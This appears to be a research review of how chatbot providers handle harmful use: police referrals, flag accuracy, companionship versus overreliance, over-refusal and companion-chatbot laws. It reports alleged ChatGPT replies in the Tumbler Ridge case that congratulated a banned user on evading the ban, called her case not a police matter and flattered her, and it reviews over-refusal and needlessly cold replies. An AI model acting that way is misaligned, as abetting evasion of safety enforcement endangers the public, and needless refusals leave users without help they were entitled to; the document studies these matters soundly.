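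These tests measure missed alerts but not unnecessary ones, so a system that messaged parents after every sad conversation would have passed both. Reviewers may also have recognised that some accounts were tests, though nobody outside the company can tell which conversations a reviewer saw.

### Deciding whether to call the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, it is undisputed that OpenAI flagged and banned the account in June 2025 but did not alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for this in April 2026. Most other details come from lawsuits, including quotations from the chats that became public in December.

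The plaintiffs allege that the suspect opened a second account on the same device and kept talking to ChatGPT for months. In the messages they quote, the chatbot congratulated her on escaping the ban and told her that, since nobody had contacted her, it was almost certainly OpenAI enforcing its terms and not a police matter. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes these filings, in which the plaintiffs also accuse ChatGPT of flattering her and encouraging her wish for notoriety. The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) found that she had planned violence and role-played or imagined mass shootings in dozens of chats, and had pushed past ChatGPT's refusals.

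OpenAI and the plaintiffs dispute who decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies it. British Columbia has also sued over the failure to warn (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). In December 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court handling the survivors' and families' cases to dismiss them, citing users' constitutional right to receive information and ideas. In a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

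It seems to me that a provider's weakest option is to ban a user for planning violence and tell nobody else. As the case shows, such a ban alerts the user, ends the provider's view of that account and leaves everyone who could intervene uninformed.

The word "imminent" in OpenAI's test adds to the difficulty. A plan can be credible eight months before an attack without being imminent, and a company that closes the account then may never see the plan become imminent.

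OpenAI now refers more cases to law enforcement. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company claimed that these referrals help disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support.

In one case, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man was released after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

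The other is a cyberstalking case in Florida, apparently the one that The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, describes with quotations from the Palm Beach Post. A man allegedly told ChatGPT about lying in wait for his former partner at her gym after she blocked him. OpenAI gave federal agents two months of his messages, and a deputy who read them saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning. He resembles the man with the climbing questions, except that he stated his intentions openly. Here too, the logs did not include ChatGPT's replies. Investigators should want them because they can show whether the user was writing fiction with the chatbot, or whether the chatbot encouraged the user.

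Anthropic faced similar decisions. In August 2026, a Claude user said he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and reported him to the San Francisco police. He had sent the messages on a Friday afternoon, but the police did not get the report until the following Tuesday morning. He said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been charged. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Software flagged her messages, reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

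Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic publishes no threshold for reporting users and doesn't explain who decides or how quickly, but doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet in either case. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports by Anthropic that year over threats to its staff and offices. Five involved threats made in Claude conversations, and the company identified users even when its own security staff doubted the threats. A provider may well be quicker to report a threat against its own employees than one against a user's former girlfriend.

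### Missed warnings and wrong reports

The disagreement over referrals is partly about how sure a provider should be before reporting a user. Let p be the chance that the user would attack someone, B the expected benefit of reporting a real attacker, and C the harm done by reporting someone who would not attack. Reporting does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). If B is 99 times C, the provider should report anyone with more than a 1% chance of attacking. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 reports would concern people who would not have attacked anyone.

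The case for intervention depends on B being large, since a single missed warning can lead to many deaths. But B also depends on what the police can do. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had already visited the suspect's home over mental health concerns and temporarily removed firearms from it. The plaintiffs argue that a referral might have shown police how serious the situation was. That is plausible, though the police had not prevented the attack with the information they already had. If police could act usefully in only a tenth as many cases, B would fall to 9.9 times C and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

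The case for restraint rests on C, which is easy to underestimate. A wrong report can bring armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis, or lead to weeks in custody. It also exposes conversations the person thought were private. Reporting can also harm people who are never reported. If users learn that typing a violent thought can lead to an arrest, some will stop confiding in chatbots, including a few who might have accepted help. People who are planning violence may also learn to hide it, so a lower threshold for reporting could eventually make detection worse. Nobody knows how many people would react in these ways.

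These considerations favour different thresholds for different responses. A weak signal is enough for a helpline banner, because showing one unnecessarily does little harm. A parental alert needs a stronger signal, particularly because home is not safe for every teenager. A police report is easiest to justify when the user names a victim and describes steps already taken offline, as the man in Florida allegedly did, and hardest to justify when the user is a danger only to themselves.

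### Do any of these responses change outcomes?

There is very little public evidence that referrals prevent violence. The Florida stalking case is probably the best example of a useful referral, since the man was allegedly also harassing the woman in real life. Even there, we can't know from an arrest what he would have done otherwise. The Brazilian case is weaker because the accused contests the accusation. Two chosen examples out of more than 200 referrals can't show how often a referral prevents violence, and OpenAI has not published how many led to an arrest, a charge or nothing at all.

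The evidence on milder responses is no better. Anthropic describes how people can reach a helpline through its banner, but not how many do so or whether they are safer afterwards. The audit of Ash can't show whether the chatbot's calming reply or the earlier crisis resources helped the user whose urge to self-harm passed. The tests of parental alerts don't cover what happens after an alert reaches the parent's inbox. In one clear case, Tumbler Ridge, a banned user allegedly came straight back.

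Providers could gather better evidence. A provider could randomly vary the wording or timing of a banner and count how many people contact a helpline. It could also ask police what they found and compare cases just above and just below its threshold for reporting, since withholding police reports at random would be unethical. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, that will cover how effective its safeguards are. It has not committed to publishing how many referrals it makes in each country, how many accounts it bans or how many chats it ends.

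## Why is harmful use hard to tell from ordinary companionship?

Every response to a flagged conversation depends on the flag being right, but flags are often wrong in emotional conversations. People whose use is harmful write many of the same things as people whose use is harmless, and researchers disagree about where healthy attachment ends. Harmful use is also rare enough that even an accurate detector can flag more harmless users than harmful ones. Providers seldom find out what happened to the people they flagged or missed.

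### One message, three histories

Suppose a user tells a chatbot late at night, "Thank you for staying up with me. You're the only one I can really talk to."

The message might come from a widower who has talked to the chatbot most evenings since his wife died, usually about his garden and his daughter's visits. He is exaggerating a little, and a warm reply would be fine. The sender might instead be a student who has said in the past hour that she no longer answers her friends' calls, has given away her cat, and feels calm for the first time in weeks. Her message may be a goodbye, and a reply that was only warm could miss an emergency. Or the sender might be a man who has asked the chatbot to play a lonely divorcee so that he can practice defrauding a real one, and a warm reply would help him do that.

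A classifier that read only the message would have to give the student, the widower and the fraudster the same label. Reading the conversation history would separate the student from the widower, but it might not identify the fraudster. If he never mentions his real target, his transcript could look just like one from someone who enjoys romantic role-play.

The usual warning signs of harmful use are also very common among ordinary users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year. During the trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at an average of 68 out of 100 across versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold to very warm. A system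 that treated personal disclosure as a warning sign would therefore flag many ordinary people.

Rehearsal has innocent uses too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about companion chatbots. Some posters used role-play to try out pronouns or to approach painful experiences indirectly. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

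Romance scammers imitate sincere affection. Gressel and colleagues based their 250 test dialogues on a scammer's playbook, which included flattery, daily routines, expressions of concern and talk of a shared future, all of which are also things couples do. Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter flagged 98% of a comparison set of tax scams, which use openly threatening and urgent language, but it didn't correctly identify any of the romance scams.

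OpenAI's filter flagged more of the romance dialogues (18.8%), but when the researchers read the flagged messages, they found that every flag was a mistake. For example, the filter had labelled some affectionate teasing as harassment. Counting flags alone would therefore overstate how well the filter detects scams.

### Where reliance becomes overreliance

Even someone who knew the widower's whole history might not know whether his evenings with the chatbot were a problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed attempt to draw this line. It defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which it doesn't class as a problem in itself. Reliance becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy. The paper separates overreliance from relational harm, meaning bad consequences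 that the relationship causes or worsens, because either can occur without the other.

Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. The researchers applied it to 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing transcripts that were only storytelling. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the transcripts and observable harm in 10.5%.

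The table shows seven of the behaviours. Its last column gives the best F1 score (0 to 1) among the automated detectors.

| Behaviour | Times found | Transcripts (of 114) | Best detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Depending on the AI for comfort or closeness | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Deferring to the AI about feelings or personal decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
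| Claiming that the AI is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively after trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 63.2% figure mostly measures behaviour that many people would call companionship. Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a companion account for 62% of the 1,711 instances. The last three behaviours in the table come closest to the "compulsive" and "exclusive" parts of the definition, and together they account for 1.3%. Five transcripts contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of the behaviours. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, and they advise looking for recurring combinations.

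The harm labels are also open to dispute. One chatbot encouraged a user to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was starting to hate herself. The researchers give this as an example of negative emotions linked to the AI, but most safety guidance would recommend suggesting a therapist. Another user felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, a realisation that may have been good for both of them. The taxonomy also lists dependence as both a behaviour and a harm, so the two will sometimes occur together by definition.

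Between three and five of the researchers labelled each transcript independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The median was 0.76 across the 36 categories for which they could calculate it, which is good for such subtle material. Agreement was lowest, at 0.531, for compulsive return. (The other 13 categories were harms that never appeared in the final labels.)

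However, the people labelling the transcripts were co-authors who had practised together and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement shows that trained readers can apply the rules consistently, but not whether the rules correctly separate harmful use from ordinary companionship. For example, labellers could agree that a user called her chatbot irreplaceable and still disagree about whether that is bad for her.

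The researchers then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup performed satisfactorily, with an F1 of 0.70 or more. No setup found any of the six instances of compulsive return or of feeling less need to talk to others. These two behaviours are among the most worrying in the taxonomy, but six examples are too few to show that they are undetectable.

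The successful scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers compared many setups on the same data and reported the best one for each behaviour. The detectors could also use up to five turns after the message they were classifying, which wouldn't be available during a live conversation.

Namvarpour and colleagues define dependence by what someone neglects for the chatbot, not just by how often they use it. One poster described using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. By this definition, two teenagers could have the same conversation with a chatbot every evening, and only the one who neglected schoolwork and friends for it would be dependent.

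These signs of harm may not appear in a transcript. Another poster did well in several difficult classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Even their grades would not have shown a problem. A third had a panic attack after waking to find the site down, which is a strong sign of dependence, but no transcript would have recorded it because no conversation was taking place.

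These accounts show what displacement can look like but not how common it is. The posters chose to write about their experiences, and the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. The researchers used a language model to infer which posts were relevant to teenagers, and nobody verified the posters' ages.

### Rarity and wrong flags

Even if everyone agreed on the boundary between harmful use and ordinary companionship, a detector would have to find a small number of people among hundreds of millions. When so few people are affected, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it rarely makes mistakes, as in the earlier example of suicidal planning.

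The share of flags that are correct is ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of users at risk, s is the share of those users the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. The table illustrates this for 800 million weekly users and a detector that catches 95% of those at risk. The first two rows use OpenAI's 0.15% estimate, which would mean about 1.2 million people at risk. The other two use an assumed rate of one user in 10,000 for a rarer problem, because nobody knows how many people use chatbots to rehearse fraud or to manipulate a former partner.

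| Share of users at risk | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 1.14 million | 8.0 million | 12.5% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1.14 million | 0.8 million | 59% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 76,000 | 8.0 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 76,000 | 0.8 million | 9% |

Reducing false positives increases the share of correct flags far more than catching a few more of the people at risk. With a 1% false positive rate, raising detection from 95% to 100% would increase that share only from 12.5% to about 13%. At 95% detection, cutting the false positive rate to about 0.14% would make half the flags correct.

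A provider can wrongly flag fewer people by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more people at risk. If a stricter setting wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless users and caught half of those at risk, 88% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 600,000 at-risk people every week.

Human reviewers can remove many wrong flags, but in the first row of the table, the detector produces about 9.1 million flags a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take around 19,000 full-time reviewers.

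Wrong flags also add up over time. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of harmless users each week, about 41% of all harmless users would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same people, such as those who write dark fiction or grieve openly, so fewer people would be affected, but each of them more often.

The same problem affects the scores of Nguyen and colleagues' detectors, because one in five test messages showed the behaviour being detected. In the full set of transcripts, people deferred to the AI about feelings or personal decisions in only 87 of 12,726 messages (0.7%). Suppose the best detector for this behaviour had a precision and recall of 93% in the test, which would fit its F1 score. It would then have wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the test messages that didn't show the behaviour. At that rate, it would flag about 81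 messages correctly and 218 wrongly in the full set, so its precision would fall to 27%.

The actual drop in precision might be smaller, because half of the other messages in the test showed another behaviour in the taxonomy, which made them harder to distinguish from the target behaviour than ordinary conversation would be. If all the mistakes came from those messages, precision in the full set would be about 67%. The researchers warn against treating their scores as estimates of precision in real use.

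### What happens to people afterwards

A reviewer who labels a conversation harmful is usually predicting harm or judging that it is probably already happening. If the widower logs off after his message, the provider doesn't know whether he phones his daughter the next morning or stops seeing her. If the student never writes again, she may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or come to harm.

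A classifier trained on reviewers' labels learns to reproduce their judgement. If reviewers consistently mistake grief for danger, the classifier will do the same, and its accuracy score will still look good because the test uses labels from the same reviewers.

Researchers outside the companies have even less evidence. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team studying how unhealthy attachments develop. Chatbot conversations are usually private, so the team relies partly on court documents and simulated conversations. The court documents show what happened to people only in cases that went badly enough for somebody to sue.

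Online forums have a similar bias. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. People who have benefited from a companion have little reason to post in either.

Trials and longitudinal studies give a fairer picture because they include people who weren't harmed, and some have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, college students given a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being than those who weren't, but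 the study didn't test whether another supportive app would have worked as well.

In a comparison from the same review that was less favourable to chatbots, texting a randomly assigned student or other peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

In a trial by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants became slightly less lonely over time but also socialised slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This doesn't show that the extra time caused the loneliness, since lonely people may have talked for longer.

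The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers stronger evidence about cause. They altered the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Immediately after a conversation, the warmer versions had improved people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones had, but this benefit shrank over the month. People also felt sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended. By the end of the month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The confidence intervals rule out an average effect larger than about a tenth of a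 standard deviation on either measure.

Twenty-three percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers interpret as an early sign of dependency, though it isn't a clinical diagnosis. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. That is a difference of about four percentage points, so the pattern must have been fairly common among users of the cold versions too.

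The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or UK politics. After a month, those who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had only one conversation, while those who discussed politics were better off than that group. Emotional conversations may therefore have displaced something more helpful without doing direct harm. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

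The trial suggests that a month of brief daily conversations does the average adult little lasting good or harm. It provides little evidence about people who choose to talk for hours or people already in crisis.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people in the United States who already used the companion app Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Many also became more attached to chatbots. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described their relationship with one in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

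Reduced in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the estimated association between intensive use and well-being, so the researchers' claim that it mainly explains the link seems too strong. More intensive users did spend less time with others in person, but this accounted for only about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use. The remaining direct association was 0.06, although it wasn't statistically significant.

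The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside well-being. People may have turned to chatbots because their friends had moved away or because they had become depressed.

Average effects can also hide large differences between people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that companions' psychological effects vary substantially with age, attachment style and patterns of use. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person is already in, good or bad. Interviews can't test that explanation, but if it is right, knowing that someone is in love with a chatbot is little help in judging whether the relationship is harming them.

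### Would more context solve the problem?

One possible remedy is for a safety system to read more of what a person has written. This helps most when users send similar messages but have different histories. The student's earlier messages make her thanks sound like a goodbye, and a note carried over from a previous chat could do the same.

Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for conversations in which intimacy grows quickly and the subject then turns to money, which should help detect some fraud. But in the operations they studied, low-level workers built the victim's trust and then handed the conversation to a manager, who asked for the money. If only the workers used a chatbot, even their complete transcripts might not include the request for money.

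More context only partly helps distinguish reliance from overreliance. A longer record can show whether someone defers to the chatbot once or every evening, and whether they keep coming back after saying they want to stop. Nguyen and colleagues often lacked such a record. Among the 63 users whose transcripts had usable dates, half had histories covering only two or three hours.

Even a complete record of a widower's evening conversations with a chatbot wouldn't show whether they were good for him, because he might never mention whether he still sees his friends. Deciding how much comfort a person should take from a machine also involves a judgement about how people ought to live, and reading more of the conversations won't make everyone agree on that.

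Context can reduce false positives. In one of the experiments described earlier, letting a detector read a user's previous messages cut its false positive rate from 51% to 22%. But because dangerous users are rare, the rate would have to fall to 0.14% in the illustration for half the flags to be right. A longer record also contains more bad days, so a system that flags a person for any one alarming passage may flag more harmless people the longer it watches them.

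Longer transcripts help least with learning how a person fared afterward, unless the person comes back and describes what happened. Researchers who followed Character.AI users asked them how they were doing. A provider could do the same by inviting a random sample of consenting users, both flagged and unflagged, to answer a short survey some weeks later. The results would need careful interpretation, because the most intensive chatbot users in the first Character.AI survey were among the least likely to complete the second.

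## What does stricter protection cost people who mean no harm?

Leading chatbots rarely refuse a harmless message sent on its own. Most of the distress that users describe comes from a chatbot turning cold partway through a conversation, a company replacing a familiar model, or a character disappearing because of a new rule. Researchers have recorded these experiences but haven't established how common they are or how long the distress lasts. There is also little evidence of how much harm the stricter rules prevent.

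### Refusals of single messages

Anthropic measures over-refusal with single messages that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. The table shows the share of these messages that four Claude models declined in tests Anthropic published in June 2026.

| Model | All subjects, no system prompt | All subjects, claude.ai | Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai |
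|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 0.23% | 0.39% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.99% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

These rates are low, but the claude.ai system prompt usually raises them. For Sonnet 5, the prompt cut potentially harmful replies to risky messages about suicide and self-harm from 1.20% to 0.18%, but raised refusals of harmless messages from 0.15% to 0.45%. Per thousand messages of each kind, that is about ten fewer harmful replies and three more needless refusals. If harmless messages outnumber risky ones by more than about 3.4 to one, the added refusals outnumber the harmful replies prevented. The prompt may still be worth using, because a harmful reply to someone at risk can do far more damage than a refusal. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer harmless messages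 with the prompt and handled risky ones about as well as without it.

The over-refusal test only counts replies in which the model declines to engage, so a model can lecture the user and still pass. In its broader audit of Sonnet 5, Anthropic found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic's multi-turn tests cover risky conversations, and it publishes no score for how often a model becomes cold in long, harmless ones.

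Coldness is also harder to define than refusal. In OpenAI's example of how it teaches ChatGPT to answer someone who prefers talking to AI, the reply thanks the user, then explains that the chatbot is there to add to what people offer, not replace it. The widower who thanks a chatbot for staying up with him might find that kind, or feel told off for being lonely. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

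### A change of tone late in a conversation

Some research tests over-refusal across several turns, though not in emotional conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gave four models 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, with up to four of the model's previous replies as context. Refusals became more common as the conversations went on. The paper attributes this to replies gradually diverging from those the script was written for, which makes the context fit later prompts less well. If so, part of the increase comes from using a fixed script, and a real user who adapts to each reply might see a smaller increase.

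*EmoRSS* found that distress can also increase over-refusal of single messages, but there seems to be no published test of distress in a long, harmless conversation.

A mistaken refusal does less harm if the user can correct it. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether users can do so, using requests that sound harmful but have a benign purpose. The simulated user explains that purpose in some conversations, and in others only objects, rephrases or says nothing of substance. The comparison is useful because a good model should respond to new information but not to persistence alone, since a model that gives in to every objection would be pleasant for harmless users but also easy to misuse.

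Repeating the same refusal is a poor alternative. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the conversation stalls and the user escalates or leaves. The paper recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a constructive next step. This fits the evidence on gradual misuse, since a model can keep a limit in place without ending the conversation.

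*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the damage from a sudden, scripted refusal "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It cites users who found such refusals arbitrary or unsettling, and who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". The paper argues that cutting off a therapy-like conversation can isolate someone in severe distress, which may increase the physical danger the refusal was meant to reduce. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often it happens.

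A fairly simple direct test would be to write long conversations about bereavement or loneliness that contain no danger, and have people mark any reply where the chatbot's tone changes without good reason. Adding matched conversations that do become dangerous would show whether a model keeps a steady tone only because it misses real risk.

### When a companion changes or disappears

The best-documented reaction to a changed chatbot came in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English after the switch. One Japanese user had cried all morning, and an English-speaking user compared the change to losing a companion. Not all of the anger came from grief, since other people complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly or performed unevenly.

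*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how the protest continued under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw the model from its developer service that February. Users called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". The paper tested such claims clinically and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, users may have missed GPT-4o's familiar manner more than empathy as a clinician would score it.

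Some users had become attached to a particular character. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user insists that a companion called Rui would not be Rui without GPT-4o. Others credited the model with saving them from anxiety or depression. These accounts come from people campaigning to keep a product, so they don't show how many users felt the same way or whether the newer models left users worse off.

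According to OpenAI, clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies about self-harm and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Some users who mourned GPT-4o may therefore have lost a model that was worse for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because people who love a model may oppose its withdrawal. Their protests can be evidence of both a real loss and unhealthy dependence.

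In 2025, OpenAI caused a smaller version of the same change by rerouting sensitive conversations, so someone who had chosen one model could get a reply from another. OpenAI presented this as a safety improvement but didn't report how many harmless conversations it rerouted or how those users responded. Rare risks are hard to detect without false positives, so some rerouted users presumably didn't need a different model.

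The most abrupt loss came in China, where the two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down users' custom characters on 15 July 2026, the day a national rule on AI companions took effect. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that users had ten days' notice. Some users mourned characters that spoke like dead relatives or partners, while some parents were relieved.

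ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. In September, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) found users who still felt an "emotional void". The headline of Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) refers to millions of bereft people, but that figure is closer to the number who had used such characters than to the number who grieved.

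Much of this distress may have come from how the companies complied. The rule forbids designs that induce emotional dependence, but it leaves providers to decide what counts as "sustained emotional interaction". Just Security describes the shutdowns as fast, blunt decisions made under uncertainty. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. A longer transition could have softened the shock without weakening the rule.

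### What the broad rules require

Companies and governments have increasingly adopted rules that apply to whole groups of users, whatever an individual conversation contains.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's policy | Users under 18 | No open-ended chat | November 2025 |
| OpenAI's teen limits | Users it believes may be under 18 | No romantic role-play; stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders | In use |
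| California's SB 243 | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; a suicide and self-harm protocol | January 2026 |
| China's companion rule | Everyone, with extra duties for minors | No design that induces dependence; reminders after two hours; no virtual partners for minors | July 2026 |
| New York's feature ban | Minors and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | No simulated relationships, flattery or claims to human emotions | January 2027 |
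| California's Adam's Law | Minors, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine age | Risk assessments and audits; memory and push notifications off by default | Mostly July 2027 |

Apparently no one has published an evaluation of whether any of these rules makes users safer. OpenAI publishes scores for how its models behave with simulated teenagers and on difficult examples involving teenagers, but not for how real teenagers fare. Character.AI's policy has been in place for about a year. A useful evaluation of it would have to follow the teenagers who lost access, including those who moved to other apps.

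The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean better detection, more distress or more false positives. The law also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

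Other states have followed. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve such laws by September 2026, with those in New York, California and Hawaii already in force. All twelve require providers to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. Oregon's law, which starts in 2027, is unusually well suited to harm that builds up over a conversation because it also requires further intervention, informed by clinical practice, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

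Most of these laws apply their protections for minors only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. Adam's Law, which California passed in September 2026, is stricter and requires operators to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law defines companion chatbots by what they can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

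### When two protections conflict

New York's feature ban, signed in October 2026, is the most detailed of these laws about what a chatbot may say. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the head of Common Sense Media called it the strongest children's AI safety law in the country, while Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum questioned where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

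The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life from a previous session, or from more than twelve hours earlier. It has no exception for safety. Read literally, it would prevent a chatbot from using a teenager's disclosure of suicidal thoughts on Monday to interpret a question on Thursday, the kind of use OpenAI's safety summaries are designed for.

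The law also bans unsolicited questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. This should stop a companion chatbot from prying into a child's feelings to keep them talking, but it could also stop a chatbot from asking a withdrawn teenager whether they are all right. The state's attorney general can issue regulations that could clarify both points. Until then, a cautious company might remove the features that help it notice gradual harm, since each violation can cost up to $25,000.

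The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier definition in the bill was too broad, because it would cover homework tools, language-learning apps and other products that pose no companionship risk. The final law exempts some tools that can't respond outside a narrow purpose, but it still covers general-purpose chatbots. A teenager could still use one for homework if it didn't flatter them or pretend to be a friend.

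### Broad rules or case-by-case detection?

Broad rules have the advantage that nobody has to work out what a user intends. Enforcing a ban on romantic role-play with minors means checking the user's age and the chatbot's behaviour, which is easier than judging whether affection is healthy. Broad rules can also take effect before anyone recognises a problem in a particular conversation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in 2026 that the full effects of children turning to AI for connection are unknown, which is a reasonable argument for precaution.

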